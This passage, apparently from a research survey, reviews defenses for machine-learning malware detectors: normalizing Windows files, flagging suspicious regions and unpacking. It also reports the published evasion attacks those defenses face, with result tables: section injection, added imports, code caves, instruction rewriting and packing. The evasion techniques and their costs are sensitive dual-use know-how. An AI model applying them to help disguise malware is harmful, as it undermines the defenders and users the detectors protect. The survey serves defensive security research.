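Abusnaina and colleagues report that random gap bytes cut the detection rate of the fully cleaned EMBER model from 24.53% to 5.70%, although they write that gap resetting eliminates the attack on gaps. The two rates would be equal if the normalizer had returned the same file with and without the random bytes.

An error in this one run seems more likely than a general failure of gap resetting. With all three steps in place, the other four models had identical detection rates with and without the attack, as did EMBER in the test with downloaders and spyware. The fully cleaned EMBER model's detection rate also fell much less at 3% false positives, from 36.28% to 34.78%. Many malicious files probably scored just above the 1% threshold, so a small difference in their features was enough to push them below it. Still, the paper doesn't mention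 the discrepancy, and there is a smaller one for the EMBER model with gap resetting alone (52.98% against 50.88%). Someone would have to repeat the experiment to determine the cause.

### Section injection and the other models

None of the three steps removes an injected section, and applying all three reduced EMBER's detection of malware altered by this section-injection attack from 30.73% to 17.46%. Overlay removal alone gave the best result, 39.00%. Header sanitization discarded evidence without protecting against this attack.

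Other models lost less from cleaning. The next table gives their detection rates at 1% false positives. The image model turns each file into a grayscale picture, one pixel per byte, and passes it to a neural network for images. Monotonic EMBER uses only the EMBER features whose values cannot fall when an attacker adds content. Abusnaina and colleagues built the graph model themselves.

| Model | Cleaning | Unaltered malware | Header stripping | Padding | Random gap bytes | Section injection |
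|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | None | 52.17% | 46.53% | 0.80% | 52.32% | 31.63% |
| Image model | All three | 45.46% | 45.46% | 45.46% | 45.46% | 42.12% |
| MalConv | None | 46.93% | 27.37% | 47.90% | 46.62% | 31.19% |
| MalConv | All three | 40.75% | 40.75% | 40.75% | 40.75% | 31.51% |
| Monotonic EMBER | None | 33.70% | 29.03% | 33.70% | 33.68% | 17.77% |
| Monotonic EMBER | All three | 27.87% | 27.87% | 27.87% | 27.87% | 26.74% |
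| Graph model | None | 50.50% | 48.59% | 50.50% | 50.20% | 48.93% |
| Graph model | All three | 51.74% | 51.74% | 51.74% | 51.74% | 51.33% |

The image model benefited most. Cleaning lowered its result on unaltered malware by 6.7 points but raised its worst result under attack from 0.80% to 42.12%. The gain outweighs the loss for this model, but not for another detector given the same cleaning.

Padding did not hurt MalConv, which is surprising for a network that reads raw bytes. One reason may be that the attacker copied benign content without optimizing it against the network. Another may be MalConv's length limit, since the network never reads an overlay that starts beyond it. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each part of a file contributed to the verdicts of MalConv and a similar network on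 420 files. The overlay's share was zero for both, but most of the files were longer than the one megabyte that this version of MalConv accepts.

Perasso and colleagues attribute a much larger share of MalConv's response to the unused space between sections, 26% in benign files and 9% in malware. For the other network, the shares were 41% and 11%. In Abusnaina and colleagues' experiment, however, MalConv detected almost the same proportion of unaltered malware with gap resetting (47.05%) as without it (46.93%). The retrained network may have found equally useful evidence elsewhere. It may also have lost little because the gaps in benign files usually contain zeros already. In that case, adding gap resetting without retraining is risky, since the old model may have learned to treat zeros in the gaps as a sign of a benign file.

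Abusnaina and colleagues designed the graph model to withstand section injection. It describes each section separately by its readable strings, its byte counts and the short byte sequences it contains. A neural network combines these descriptions within each section but not across sections. If f is the description of a file, X the original program and P the injected section, then

f(X ∪ P) = f(X) ∪ f(P)

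so the new section adds its own description and leaves the others as they were. A set of decision trees then scores the file from these descriptions and from monotonic features of the whole file.

After cleaning, this model detected 51.33% of malware under section injection, but it detected only 51.74% of unaltered malware. Without any cleaning, it still detected at least 48.59% under every attack, so most of its robustness comes from its design rather than the cleaning steps. Abusnaina and colleagues acknowledge that packing remains a weakness.

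The experiment gives less evidence of how these models would fare against an attacker who adapts. This hardly matters for padding, because the normalizer deletes whatever the attacker appends. But injected sections stay in the file, and the attacker in the experiment took them from Windows system files without checking their effect on the model. An attacker who tried many sections and kept the most effective might do better. But the models had learned what benign files look like from Windows installations, so content from Windows may have been unusually good at fooling them.

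Abusnaina and colleagues also submitted the files to five commercial engines, from Avast, Arcabit, McAfee, BitDefender and Malwarebytes, but didn't identify which results came from which engine. Cleaning raised the detection of unaltered malware for four of the five, in one case from 82.22% to 92.61%, and lowered it for the fifth from 89.32% to 83.68%. The researchers suggest that cleaning removed misleading content that was already in some of the malware. Alternatively, the engines may tend to flag any file with stripped headers, including benign ones. False positive rates for the engines would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give them.

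Section injection reduced detection for all five engines. The largest drop was from 73.19% to 14.26%, and after cleaning the same engine detected 13.50%.

### What cleaning can delete

The benign files all came from default Windows installations, so the experiment hardly tested how overlay removal affects software that people download. Installers are the main concern because many consist of a small generic program followed by the software to be installed, usually compressed. Hexacorn's *File Formats ZOO* names Nullsoft Scriptable Install System (NSIS) and Inno Setup as the most popular tools for making installers and says there are hundreds of others. An NSIS installer holds all of its installation data after the last section, according to Docs.rs' *nsis 0.1.2*, which documents a program for reading these installers.

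Hexacorn's *Appended data* reports that, in a large collection of legitimate installers, 131,876 overlays began with the marker of a CAB archive, 36,359 with that of Inno Setup and 24,883 with that of a Zip archive. Removing the overlay leaves the detector with only the generic program at the front of each file. Hexacorn notes that malware with appended data usually abuses a popular installer, so malicious files have this problem too. Mertens warns that an overlay may also hold settings or code that the malware uses when it runs.

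A defender can examine the overlay separately instead of deleting it. *Extracting The Overlay Of A PE File* (Stevens, 2022) explains how analysts can save it for study. A detector could also extract the overlay, then pass the cleaned program to its model and the overlay to a scanner that opens archives and checks their contents. This takes more time, but it prevents the overlay from influencing the model while preserving its contents for inspection.

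Overlay removal usually deletes digital signatures too. *Firenze* (2022), which compares detectors using rough clues about files, treats a signature as a sign that a file is probably benign. But few of the files that reach scanners are signed. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, a study of submissions to that service, found signatures on 3.7% of Windows programs in 2022.

Tools differ on whether a signature counts as overlay. GitHub's *Improve PE size / overlay start calculations* proposes a correction to pefile, the Python library that Mertens used. According to the proposal, pefile's overlay calculation treats signatures as overlay data and mishandles files with symbol tables. Binary Refinery's *Module refinery.units.formats.pe.pestrip*, another tool for removing overlays, has a separate setting for certificates.

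A signature alone is weak evidence, because anyone can sign a file with a certificate they made themselves. Nisi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which many antivirus engines failed to properly check signatures copied from legitimate programs. A normalizer could verify the signature, remove it, and give the detector only the result of the check. An attacker could still remove a valid signature, but could not produce one without a trusted certificate.

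Header sanitization and gap resetting can also delete evidence of malware. *Firenze* treats meaningless section names as a sign that a file is malicious, but sanitization replaces all section names with the same constant. Malware can keep working code in the padding at the end of a section, since Windows often maps the padding into memory with the rest of the section. Gap resetting hides that code from the detector.

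### Reading the file as Windows does

The normalizer must also agree with the loader about where each part of the file is. This is difficult because the official specification of the format may be incomplete, as Microsoft (2017) acknowledges in the document.

The most serious discrepancy between Windows and analysis tools occurs in the rare files whose section alignment is smaller than a page of memory. Windows maps these files whole, but Nisi and colleagues found that three widely used tools still followed the section table: the antivirus program ClamAV, the pattern-matching tool yara and the reverse-engineering program radare2. The researchers could therefore build working programs whose code was partly hidden from such tools.

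This mistake would do more damage in a normalizer than in an ordinary parser, because the normalizer would delete working code as overlay and give the detector a harmless-looking remainder. It can avoid this by checking the section alignment first and leaving the file uncut if the value is below the page size.

Even a correct parser may need to account for which version of Windows will run the program. For most files, Windows XP copies up to 4,096 bytes from the start of the file into the memory area for the headers, while Windows 7 and 10 copy only as many bytes as the file declares. A program may therefore be able to read certain bytes after its headers on XP but not on the later versions. Windows 7 also rejects programs with a preferred memory address of zero, which XP and Windows 10 accept. A list of fields that execution does not need can therefore be correct for only some versions.

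Malware authors already seem to exploit such differences. ClamAV sets a limit of 96 sections, which none of the three Windows versions enforces. Nisi and colleagues monitored VirusTotal for twelve days and found 77 files with more than 96 sections. Many of those they inspected had exactly 97. If a normalizer cannot parse a file and passes it on uncleaned, attackers can easily bypass the normalizer.

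Rejecting or flagging these files would cause few false alarms. Nisi and colleagues checked 2,543 benign files for the peculiarities they had identified and found them in only three, all containing data but no code. While monitoring VirusTotal, they found 467 files with such peculiarities, and at least 20 antivirus engines flagged 73% of these as malicious.

### Flagging suspicious content instead of removing it

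A detector can treat content in a free region as a warning sign instead of deleting it. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, a detector that uses this approach and won the defenders' part of a 2020 Microsoft competition. To enter, a detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag at most 1% of benign files and classify each file within five seconds.

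PEberus first makes three checks and calls a file malware if it fails any of them:

- The slack check looks for anything other than zeros in the space between sections.
- The overlay check looks for an overlay that is very large compared with the whole file.
- The duplicate check looks for two or more identical sections, leaving out empty ones.

Files that pass go on to several models, and a file is classified as malware if any of them flags it. These models also use some normalization. None of the EMBER-based ones uses the group of header features, and three of the four receive only the bytes up to the program's virtual size, which reduces the influence of an overlay.

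The slack check suits a region that benign files rarely use. Gap resetting would protect the model from random or misleading bytes there, but it would also remove the evidence that someone had put them there. The check keeps that evidence and also catches working code in the gaps. It relies on benign files having only zeros in this space, so any compiler that leaves other values there will cause false alarms.

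Choosing between a size check and removal is harder for overlays. Legitimate installers often have large overlays, so a size check must allow for them, and an attacker can then add content that stays under the limit. Overlay removal deletes added content of any size, but it also deletes the installer's contents. PEberus combines a check for extreme cases with models that ignore part of the overlay.

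The duplicate check handles duplicate sections, which the three cleaning steps cannot address because these sections are a regular part of the program. It helps only when an attacker adds the same content more than once.

In the attackers' part of the competition, five participants tried to get 50 malware samples past the detectors. They could submit files and learn the verdict, but had no information about how the detectors worked. Of the altered samples that still functioned, 23% evaded PEberus, compared with 58% for the other competing defense and 94% for a standard EMBER model.

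Unlike the attackers in Abusnaina and colleagues' experiment, these attackers adjusted their files in response to real verdicts. Attacks that used an automated search to choose benign content and added it to the overlay or a new section never succeeded against PEberus. But Quiring and colleagues did not test the system with individual parts switched off, so the result supports the combination of checks, models and a memory of earlier submissions but does not show how much the three checks contributed.

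Adding a self-made signature worked for 18% of the files in one attack. A normalizer that removed signatures and the header's pointer to them would have completely undone this change, so stripping would have worked better than flagging in this case.

Ban and colleagues propose another way to use the whole file. Their defense computes a similarity hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when a file changes a little, and compares it with the hashes of known malware. It stopped over 90% of the altered files from their own attack. The method needs a known sample that resembles the file being checked, so it is better at catching disguised copies of known malware than new malware.

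Only one team got all 50 samples past PEberus. The team encrypted each malicious program and placed it inside another program that restored it at run time. This left no suspicious gaps to flag and no readable malicious code for the models to examine.

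## Which changes survive these cleaning steps?

Overlay removal, header sanitization and gap resetting use only the file's headers to locate the bytes they clean. An attacker can evade all three by adding misleading content that the headers declare as part of the program, or by rewriting the program's own code. To undo such changes, a normalizer has to analyze what the code does. This is easiest for an injected section that nothing refers to and hardest for transplanted code that seems to belong to the program.

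### Injected sections

A sanitizer would have to confirm that the program doesn't need an injected section before deleting it. Searching the code for references may not be enough, because programs often calculate at runtime which addresses to read. Deleting every section without a visible reference would sometimes remove data that legitimate software uses.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, measured how much an attacker gains by choosing the injected content carefully. Their attack, GAMMA, draws on 75 read-only data sections from benign programs, up to 2.5 MB in all. For each malware sample, a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly mixes and mutates its best candidates) decides what fraction of each section to inject. It minimizes

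F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s)

where x is the program, s is the list of fractions, x ⊕ s is the altered program, f is the detector's malware score and C(s) is the number of injected bytes. A larger λ makes the search favor smaller additions.

Before the attack, the EMBER model caught 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 3.9%, and MalConv caught 69% at 3.5%. The table shows detection rates for 500 malware samples after about 500 detector queries per sample, and the average amount of content added. It also shows the same attack with padding, which puts the content in the overlay.

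| Size penalty λ | EMBER, padding | EMBER, section injection | MalConv, padding | MalConv, section injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 28% (941 KB) | 14% (1,227 KB) | 6% (927 KB) | 4% (935 KB) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 33% (413 KB) | 22% (643 KB) | 6% (511 KB) | 10% (487 KB) |
| 10⁻³ | 52% (302 KB) | 57% (356 KB) | 63% (298 KB) | 39% (359 KB) |

Removing the overlay would undo the padding attack, but an attacker who switched to section injection would lose little evasive power. Against EMBER, section injection evaded detection more often than padding in two of the three settings, though it also added more content. One reason is that a new section changes the section features the model uses as well as the byte counts.

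The search is fairly quick. A query to EMBER took 0.6 seconds on average, so 500 queries take about five minutes. An attacker who sees only the verdict, not the score, can also succeed. With 30 queries per sample, section injection lowered detection to 31% for EMBER and 4% for MalConv, while adding roughly a megabyte to each file.

Demetrio and colleagues do not report running the altered samples. They rely on the attack's design, which leaves the program's own code unchanged and adds content that never executes.

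The researchers also submitted to VirusTotal 200 samples with added sections chosen to fool EMBER, and about 70 engines scanned them. The average number of engines that detected a sample fell from 46.6 to 34.5. Adding 50 KB of random bytes instead lowered it to 40.8. One engine's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 30.5% with the chosen sections, but only to 85.5% with random bytes. Content chosen to fool one detector can therefore also fool others that the attacker has never queried.

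### Added imports

Unused functions in the import table are similarly hard to remove, because confirming that the program never calls them requires analyzing its code.

In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) tested this change on 3,799 Windows files. They represented each file as 2,713 ones and zeros that record which functions it imports. Their detector combined four models and sorted files into malware and five kinds of benign software, such as office tools and multimedia programs.

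The researchers compared three ways of choosing the added functions. The first used a neural network to pick functions for each malware sample, so that the sample would resemble the kind of benign software it was already closest to. The second, simpler method used a fixed list of the most common imports for each kind of benign software. The third chose functions at random. The table shows the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

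| Functions added | Chosen for each sample | Fixed list for each kind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

The fixed lists are the closest thing here to a reusable transformation. Adding 20 functions from a fixed list lowered detection by 18.5 points, about a third of the drop from tailored choices. A longer list partly compensates, and with 50 fixed imports about half the malware evaded detection.

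Once trained, the network can choose imports for a new sample without another search, so tailoring them takes little extra work. Dautartas and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. But training the network requires a similar collection of files and knowledge of the detector's features. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points for 20 tailored imports.

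Most of this experiment changed lists of features rather than programs. The researchers also built ten real files with 50 added imports each, and the average number of VirusTotal engines that flagged them fell from 48.7 to 22.3. Each file also needed two new sections, one for a rebuilt import table and one for code that redirects existing calls. There was no comparison against files with random imports, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the choice of functions. The design should keep the programs working, but the paper reports no test runs.

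### Space opened inside existing sections

Gap resetting clears the unused bytes at the end of a section, but an attacker can also make room in the middle of one. *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* describes an attack that moves part of a section's content to the end of the file's last section and puts misleading bytes in its place. When the program starts, a small added routine copies the original content back over those bytes.

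The misleading bytes lie within the section's declared size, which a sanitizer treats as working code or data. Recovering the original content requires following what the startup routine does, a smaller version of the problem that packing poses. The attack leaves traces in the program's settings, which must make the altered section writable and have Windows load the program at a fixed address. A detector could treat these settings as warning signs, although some legitimate programs have them too.

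The attack needs a section large enough to hold the misleading bytes, which the researchers limited to 15% of the file's size. For each location, the table shows how many of 1,000 malware files they considered suitable, and how often those files evaded detection when a method using the detector's gradients chose the bytes. The last row is a baseline that appends the bytes to the file.

| Location | Suitable files | Evasion of MalConv | Evasion of MalConv2 |
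|---|---|---|---|
| Code section (.text) | 150 | 63.45% | 97.93% |
| Data section (.data) | 260 | 69.77% | 54.76% |
| Read-only data section (.rdata) | 145 | 92.31% | 16.67% |
| End of file | 500 | 16.17% | 4.01% |

At most 555 of the 1,000 files had a suitable section, and probably fewer did, because some files may be counted in more than one row. Multiplying each evasion rate by the number of suitable files gives at most about 410 files that evaded MalConv and 313 that evaded MalConv2. Despite the high percentages, only a minority of the malware evaded each detector. Of the three sections, read-only data worked best against MalConv but worst against MalConv2.

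Smaller changes would fit more files. Placing misleading bytes equal to 1% of the file size in the read-only data section still evaded MalConv 49.36% of the time. The comparison with appending may be too favorable to the new attack, because the researchers allowed at most three rounds of optimization. They cite an earlier study that reported around 60% evasion by appending after 20 rounds.

The altered samples ran in a Windows virtual machine and under a debugger. These tests could show that a program started and ran without errors, but not that every malicious function still worked. The attack was limited to unpacked 32-bit programs.

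### Rewriting the program's own code

The attacks described so far leave the program's instructions unchanged or restore them before they run. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2019) changed the instructions themselves, using techniques that other researchers had developed to protect software by giving each copy slightly different code.

A sanitizer that cleans only headers and gaps does not remove changes to the program's existing instructions. An attacker can replace an instruction with an equivalent of the same length, such as adding −4 instead of subtracting 4. Attackers can also swap the registers that a function uses or reorder instructions that do not depend on each other. These changes leave the file size the same.

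Another technique, displacement, moves a stretch of code to a new section. One jump leads to the moved code and another leads back. The attacker fills the space left behind with instructions that have no overall effect, such as adding a number to a register and then restoring the old value. Many fillers are possible, so the attacker can choose those that lower the malware score.

The attack goes through the program function by function and tries random changes. Let δ be the change in the network's numerical representation of a function's bytes, and let g be the direction in which that representation would have to move to increase the network's error. The attack keeps the change only if

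g · δ > 0

which means that the change points at least partly in the desired direction.

Lucas and colleagues tested three networks that read raw bytes: MalConv, a variant of it, and a network from the antivirus company Avast. For each network, they attacked 100 malicious programs that were unpacked, smaller than 512 KB and confidently detected before the attack. The detection threshold corresponded to a false positive rate of 0.1%. They repeated each attack ten times and counted a program as evasive if any attempt succeeded.

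Equivalent instructions alone worked for at most 52% of the programs. Displacement worked for at least 92% against every network, even when it added only 1% to the file size. When it could add up to 5%, it failed for one program against the Avast network and for none against the other two. For programs under 512 KB, 5% is at most about 26 KB, far less than GAMMA added.

These attacks used the networks' internal details. When the attacker could only submit files and see their scores, displacement still worked for 95% of programs against MalConv, 92% against the Avast network and 59% against the MalConv variant. The score-only attack took about 30 times as long.

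The researchers checked by hand that ten altered benign programs worked, and they ran a stress-testing tool on its own altered files. They also ran ten altered malware samples in an isolated environment, where all ten tried to contact the same addresses and access the same files and registry entries as before. Matching behavior is better evidence than a program merely starting, but this test covered only ten malicious samples.

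For comparison, Lucas and colleagues tested an earlier attack that appends optimized bytes. It fooled the networks almost every time, but they found that a defender could counter it by zeroing everything outside the sections that contain instructions. The same step would erase GAMMA's read-only data, but also strings and other evidence, and it leaves rewritten instructions unchanged.

A detector that does not read raw bytes may be much less sensitive to rewritten code. *Semantic-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2020) tested a code-diversification attack on detectors that represent a program as a graph of its possible execution paths. The attack evaded them less than 10% of the time, with at most 30 queries per sample. The paper attributes this to the changes' limited effect on the graph and proposes an attack that targets the graph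 directly.

### Normalizing and masking the code

Lucas and colleagues considered normalizing the code before classification. This defense works well against replacing instructions with equivalent ones because the changes are reversible. The normalizer can always write "subtract 4" the same way, whichever version the attacker chose. Register swaps and reordered instructions need more analysis because the normalizer must work out which instructions depend on each other.

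To undo displacement, a normalizer must follow each jump, move the code back to its original place and delete the filler. It can delete the filler only if it can establish that the filler has no effect. An attacker can make this very difficult with an opaque predicate, a condition whose outcome the attacker knows in advance but an analysis program cannot easily determine.

For example, n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n, so code that runs only if the product is odd never runs. A normalizer that does not recognize this must assume that the code might run. If that code changes a register, the normalizer must treat the change as real and cannot delete the instructions that lead to it. This condition is simple enough that a normalizer could be programmed to recognize it, but an attacker can construct harder ones.

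Running the program and deleting whatever did not execute has a similar weakness, because a test may miss code that the program needs only for rare inputs. Lucas and colleagues also point out that their attack changes working instructions, so deleting unreachable code would not restore the original program.

Their other defense, masking, hides random parts of the program before the network classifies it, and does not require the defender to understand the code. Masking may hide enough of the attacker's chosen bytes to restore the correct verdict, but it can also hide evidence of malware. Lucas and colleagues found it promising in some cases but expect it to only slightly hinder an attacker who prepares for it.

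Some of the defenses Lucas and colleagues explored stopped over 80% of the evasion attempts. But their success depended on the kind of attack, and none neutralized the strongest attack, which combined displacement with equivalent instructions. The researchers therefore recommend adding detection methods that do not use machine learning.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested code normalization by placing a program that simplifies machine code in front of three learning-based detectors. The paper's attack still succeeded more than 74% of the time. The paper also tested simple rules for recognizing altered malware. One caught almost all the altered samples but wrongly flagged more than half of 15,000 benign programs, so flagging suspicious code is not an easy substitute for cleaning it.

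### Benign code that pruning leaves in place

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that an attack on real programs, rather than on lists of features, has to satisfy:

- Available transformations: the attacker can use only edits that can be made to an actual program.
- Preserved semantics: the altered program must pass a set of tests showing that it still does what the attacker wants.
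- Plausibility: the result must look like a genuine program to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the edits must survive whatever cleaning the defender is likely to apply.

The last constraint has a precise form. Let T(z) be the altered version of program z, and let A be a cleaning step. The attack is robust if, for every cleaning step under consideration,

A(T(z)) = T(z)

so the cleaning finds nothing to change. A normalizer N, by contrast, defeats an attack when N(T(z)) = N(z). Many attacks fall between these two conditions. If a sanitizer zeroes the altered file's time stamp, the first equation no longer holds, but the attack still works if the rest of the change keeps the malware score low enough.

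Changes that only add declarations often don't survive cleaning. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on Android malware detectors that adds entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. A defender can remove permissions that no code uses and declared components that do not exist.

Their own attack copies a working piece of a benign app, including the statements that prepare its inputs and the other code it calls, and inserts it into the malicious app. An opaque predicate keeps the inserted code from running. A tool that removes unreachable code has to keep it because the tool cannot tell that the predicate is always false.

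Code taken from a real app brings other features with it. If x is the malicious app's list of features and δ is the change the attacker wants, the altered app has the features

x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. These may raise or lower the malware score, and the same piece of code can have different side effects in different apps. One fixed transplant is therefore unlikely to work equally well for all malware.

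The attack deals with this by collecting pieces of code in advance, up to five for each of the 500 features that the detector most strongly associates with benign apps. For every malicious app, a search then selects pieces until the predicted score is low enough. Each piece can add at most one permission, and none that Android classifies as dangerous.

The tests used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. One target was DREBIN, a linear model that checks for features such as permissions and web addresses. The other was Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Without an attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 and missed 31%.

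Every app the attack produced evaded both detectors, but this 100% success rate excludes apps on which the program-analysis software failed. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which they describe as a basic check rather than a full test.

The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the detectors. The experiment measured evasion without a pruning tool in front of the detectors, so the claim that the code survives pruning is inferred from how the attack works. The success rates may not carry over to Windows, because most compiled Windows programs are harder to take apart than Android apps, whose code keeps its division into classes and methods.

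### What each move costs the attacker

The claim that attackers will just switch techniques is most convincing for the switch from overlays to injected sections. In *MAB-Malware* (2020), appending an overlay was the most important action against two machine-learning classifiers, while changes to a few bytes had almost no effect. An attacker can add a lot of benign content in a section almost as easily as in an overlay. The method also stays reusable. In the experiment by Abusnaina and colleagues, sections copied from Windows system files substantially lowered EMBER's detection rate without any search for the best content.

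Changes inside existing sections and code are harder to turn into a reusable transformation. The same block of bytes can go into any overlay or new section, but code has to be rewritten function by function. Lucas and colleagues made 200 random variants of each of 100 programs, and no more than four programs evaded any of the three networks. Their guided attack worked far better, but it had to search again for each program and was less likely to succeed when a program had few functions it could modify.

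Attackers can reuse the search software even when they can't reuse its result. Displacement took 283 seconds per program on average, so one machine could process about 305 programs a day. Equivalent instructions took 4,424 seconds, or about 20 programs a day. Copying a fixed overlay takes almost no time. The added search time matters to an attacker who produces thousands of variants a day, but hardly at all to one who needs a single working sample.

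Building reliable software for these attacks also takes work, though most of it only has to be done once. Lucas and colleagues had to repair and extend existing tools before they could combine the changes safely. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier method of transplanting code broke most of the apps it altered. Once someone has solved these problems and shared the software, other attackers can avoid much of the work.

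An attacker who runs a guided search without knowing the detector's internal details has to submit many similar files to it. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that an operator could look for such sequences of queries. The attacker can avoid these queries by optimizing against a different model, but the result may not transfer to the detector.

Malware altered to fool one detector sometimes evades others. Lucas and colleagues submitted altered versions of 95 malware samples to VirusTotal. When the changes were designed to fool the researchers' own networks, the median number of engines that detected a sample fell from 55 to between 33 and 36. Random code changes alone lowered it to 43, probably because some engines rely on exact signatures. Against those engines, a rewriting program remains useful on many samples even without a search or any knowledge of the detector.

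## Can packed malware be unpacked before it is classified?

Rewriting code usually takes a separate search for each sample. Packing hides nearly all of a program's code in one step, and the same packer works on many programs. The packer stores the compressed or encrypted program as data in a new file, together with a short routine called the stub. When someone opens the packed file:

1. Windows loads the file and starts the stub.
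2. The stub decodes the original program into memory.
3. The stub looks up the Windows functions that the program uses and rebuilds the import table, which packers usually remove from the file.
4. The stub jumps to the first instruction of the original program, which then runs normally.

In a packed file, a static detector reads only the stub, some headers and a large block of data that looks random. Cleaning headers, gaps and overlays can't recover the packed code, and removing the overlay deletes that code if the packer stored it there.

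Packing works as a reusable transformation, and an attacker can use it without running a search or knowing anything about the detector. Cheng, Ming and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Paving the Way for Large-Scale Windows Malware Analysis*, took an old backdoor program that 36 engines on VirusTotal recognized by name and packed it in 38 ways, using single packers and combinations of packers. Between 6 and 31 engines detected each packed version.

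Most Windows malware uses packing. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined three years of files from a security company's customers and found packing in about 75% of the malware. Packing is rare in macOS malware. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) found it in only 610 samples, or 1.36% of its collection.

### The original malware normalizer

The idea of normalizing malware before scanning it goes back to *Malware Normalization* (Christodorescu, Kinder et al., 2005). Their normalizer unpacks the program, restores the order of its instructions and removes junk code, then writes a new program file that any existing scanner can read.

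To unpack a file, the normalizer runs it in an emulator, a program that imitates a whole computer. It keeps a record T of pairs (a, v), where v is the value that the program last wrote to memory address a. It stops at the first instruction whose address r satisfies

(r, v) ∈ T for some v

because the program is then about to execute something it wrote itself. Suppose the stub sits at addresses 9,000 to 9,200 and decodes the program into addresses 1,000 to 5,000. When the stub jumps to address 1,000, that address is already in the record. The normalizer copies the recorded values into the file, makes 1,000 the new starting point, and repeats the process in case another layer of packing remains.

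This method assumes that the stub produces the same code whatever the program's inputs and environment, and that the decoded code does not overwrite existing code.

Reordered code contains extra jumps that preserve the original order of execution. If a program can reach an instruction only by unconditional jumps, one of these jumps is unnecessary, and the normalizer replaces it with the code it leads to. The normalizer also deletes a stretch of code with a single entry and a single exit as junk if an automated prover can show that running it leaves every register and memory location unchanged.

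Christodorescu and colleagues tested four commercial scanners on 3,000 reordered variants of the Beagle.Y virus, additional variants with junk code, and 90 variants of the Netsky and Beagle viruses packed with seven existing packers. The table shows detection rates before and after normalization. The reordering and junk-code figures are for variants with 90% of the program altered.

| Scanner | Reordered code | Junk code | Packing |
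|---|---|---|---|
| Norton AntiVirus | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 60.0% → 75.6% |
| McAfee VirusScan | 49.7% → 100% | 17.1% → 100% | 57.8% → 94.4% |
| Sophos Anti-Virus | 0% → 100% | 4.4% → 100% | 58.9% → 83.3% |
| ClamAV | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 28.9% → 82.2% |

Reordering and junk code had no effect on Norton and ClamAV because their signatures for Beagle.Y matched its data rather than its code. The perfect scores after normalization are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers wrote the programs that scrambled the code and the normalizer that restored it, and they had to correct some files by hand when reassembling them.

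The packing results are more informative because other people wrote the packers. Some scanners missed unpacked files because their signatures depended on the program's starting address, which the normalizer recorded incorrectly for certain packers that run a little extra code before the original program. The output was therefore not quite in the normal form required for a guarantee of immunity. When the researchers corrected the address by hand, the scanners detected these files reliably. ClamAV also lacked signatures for the unpacked form of some viruses.

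Unpacking took 10 to 15 seconds per file. The normalizer did not restore the import table, so most of its output could not run, though this did not affect the scanners. The researchers did not normalize any benign programs, so the experiment gives no false positive rate.

### Unpackers for particular packers

If the defender knows which packer was used on a file, a program written for that packer can often unpack it. *Unmasking the Shadows* (2024) describes a typical procedure, which uses UPX's own utility for files packed with UPX, a popular free packer. For other packers, the researchers run the malware and use a general tool to look for code in memory that differs from the code on disk. If the recovered import table is corrupted, an analyst repairs it by hand.

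Choosing the right unpacker requires identifying the packer, which existing tools do poorly. Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, assembled 81 unpackers and about 160,000 Windows programs. They treated a successful unpacking as proof of which packer had been used. Different identification tools attributed one file to UPX, ASPack and tElock, but Themida had packed it.

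On a separate set of 30,000 programs, seven free tools named the right packer for 44.8% of packed files on average. Combining the tools' signatures raised this to 65.2%. Zhong and colleagues then extracted the checks that unpackers use to recognize their target packers from the unpackers' source code, which raised the rate to 89.6%. These checks read the file without running it. But the rates apply only to files that at least one of the 81 unpackers could open, so they are little evidence about packers that nobody has reverse-engineered. Malware authors often write their own packers. *SoK: Deep Packer Inspection* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015) cites reports that 35% of packed malware uses custom packing.

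Zhong and colleagues also improved the simpler test of whether a file is packed. The tools recognized 63.6% of packed files on average before the repairs and at least 99.0% afterward. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many unpacked files the repaired tools wrongly classify as packed. One added rule treats any file with an overlay as packed, which would include many ordinary installers. A false alarm here only wastes an unpacking attempt, but it would matter more if the detector treated packing as a sign of malware.

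In one experiment, unpacking made malware easier to classify. Across 14 classification methods tested on about 27,000 samples from 46 categories, average precision rose by 13.6 points after the packer labels were corrected and the files unpacked. The rise was 7.4 points without one method that had failed almost completely on the packed files. Two categories that looked alike when packed with the same packer became easy to tell apart. The experiment tested only how well the methods sort malware into categories, not how well they separate malware from benign software.

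### Generic unpackers

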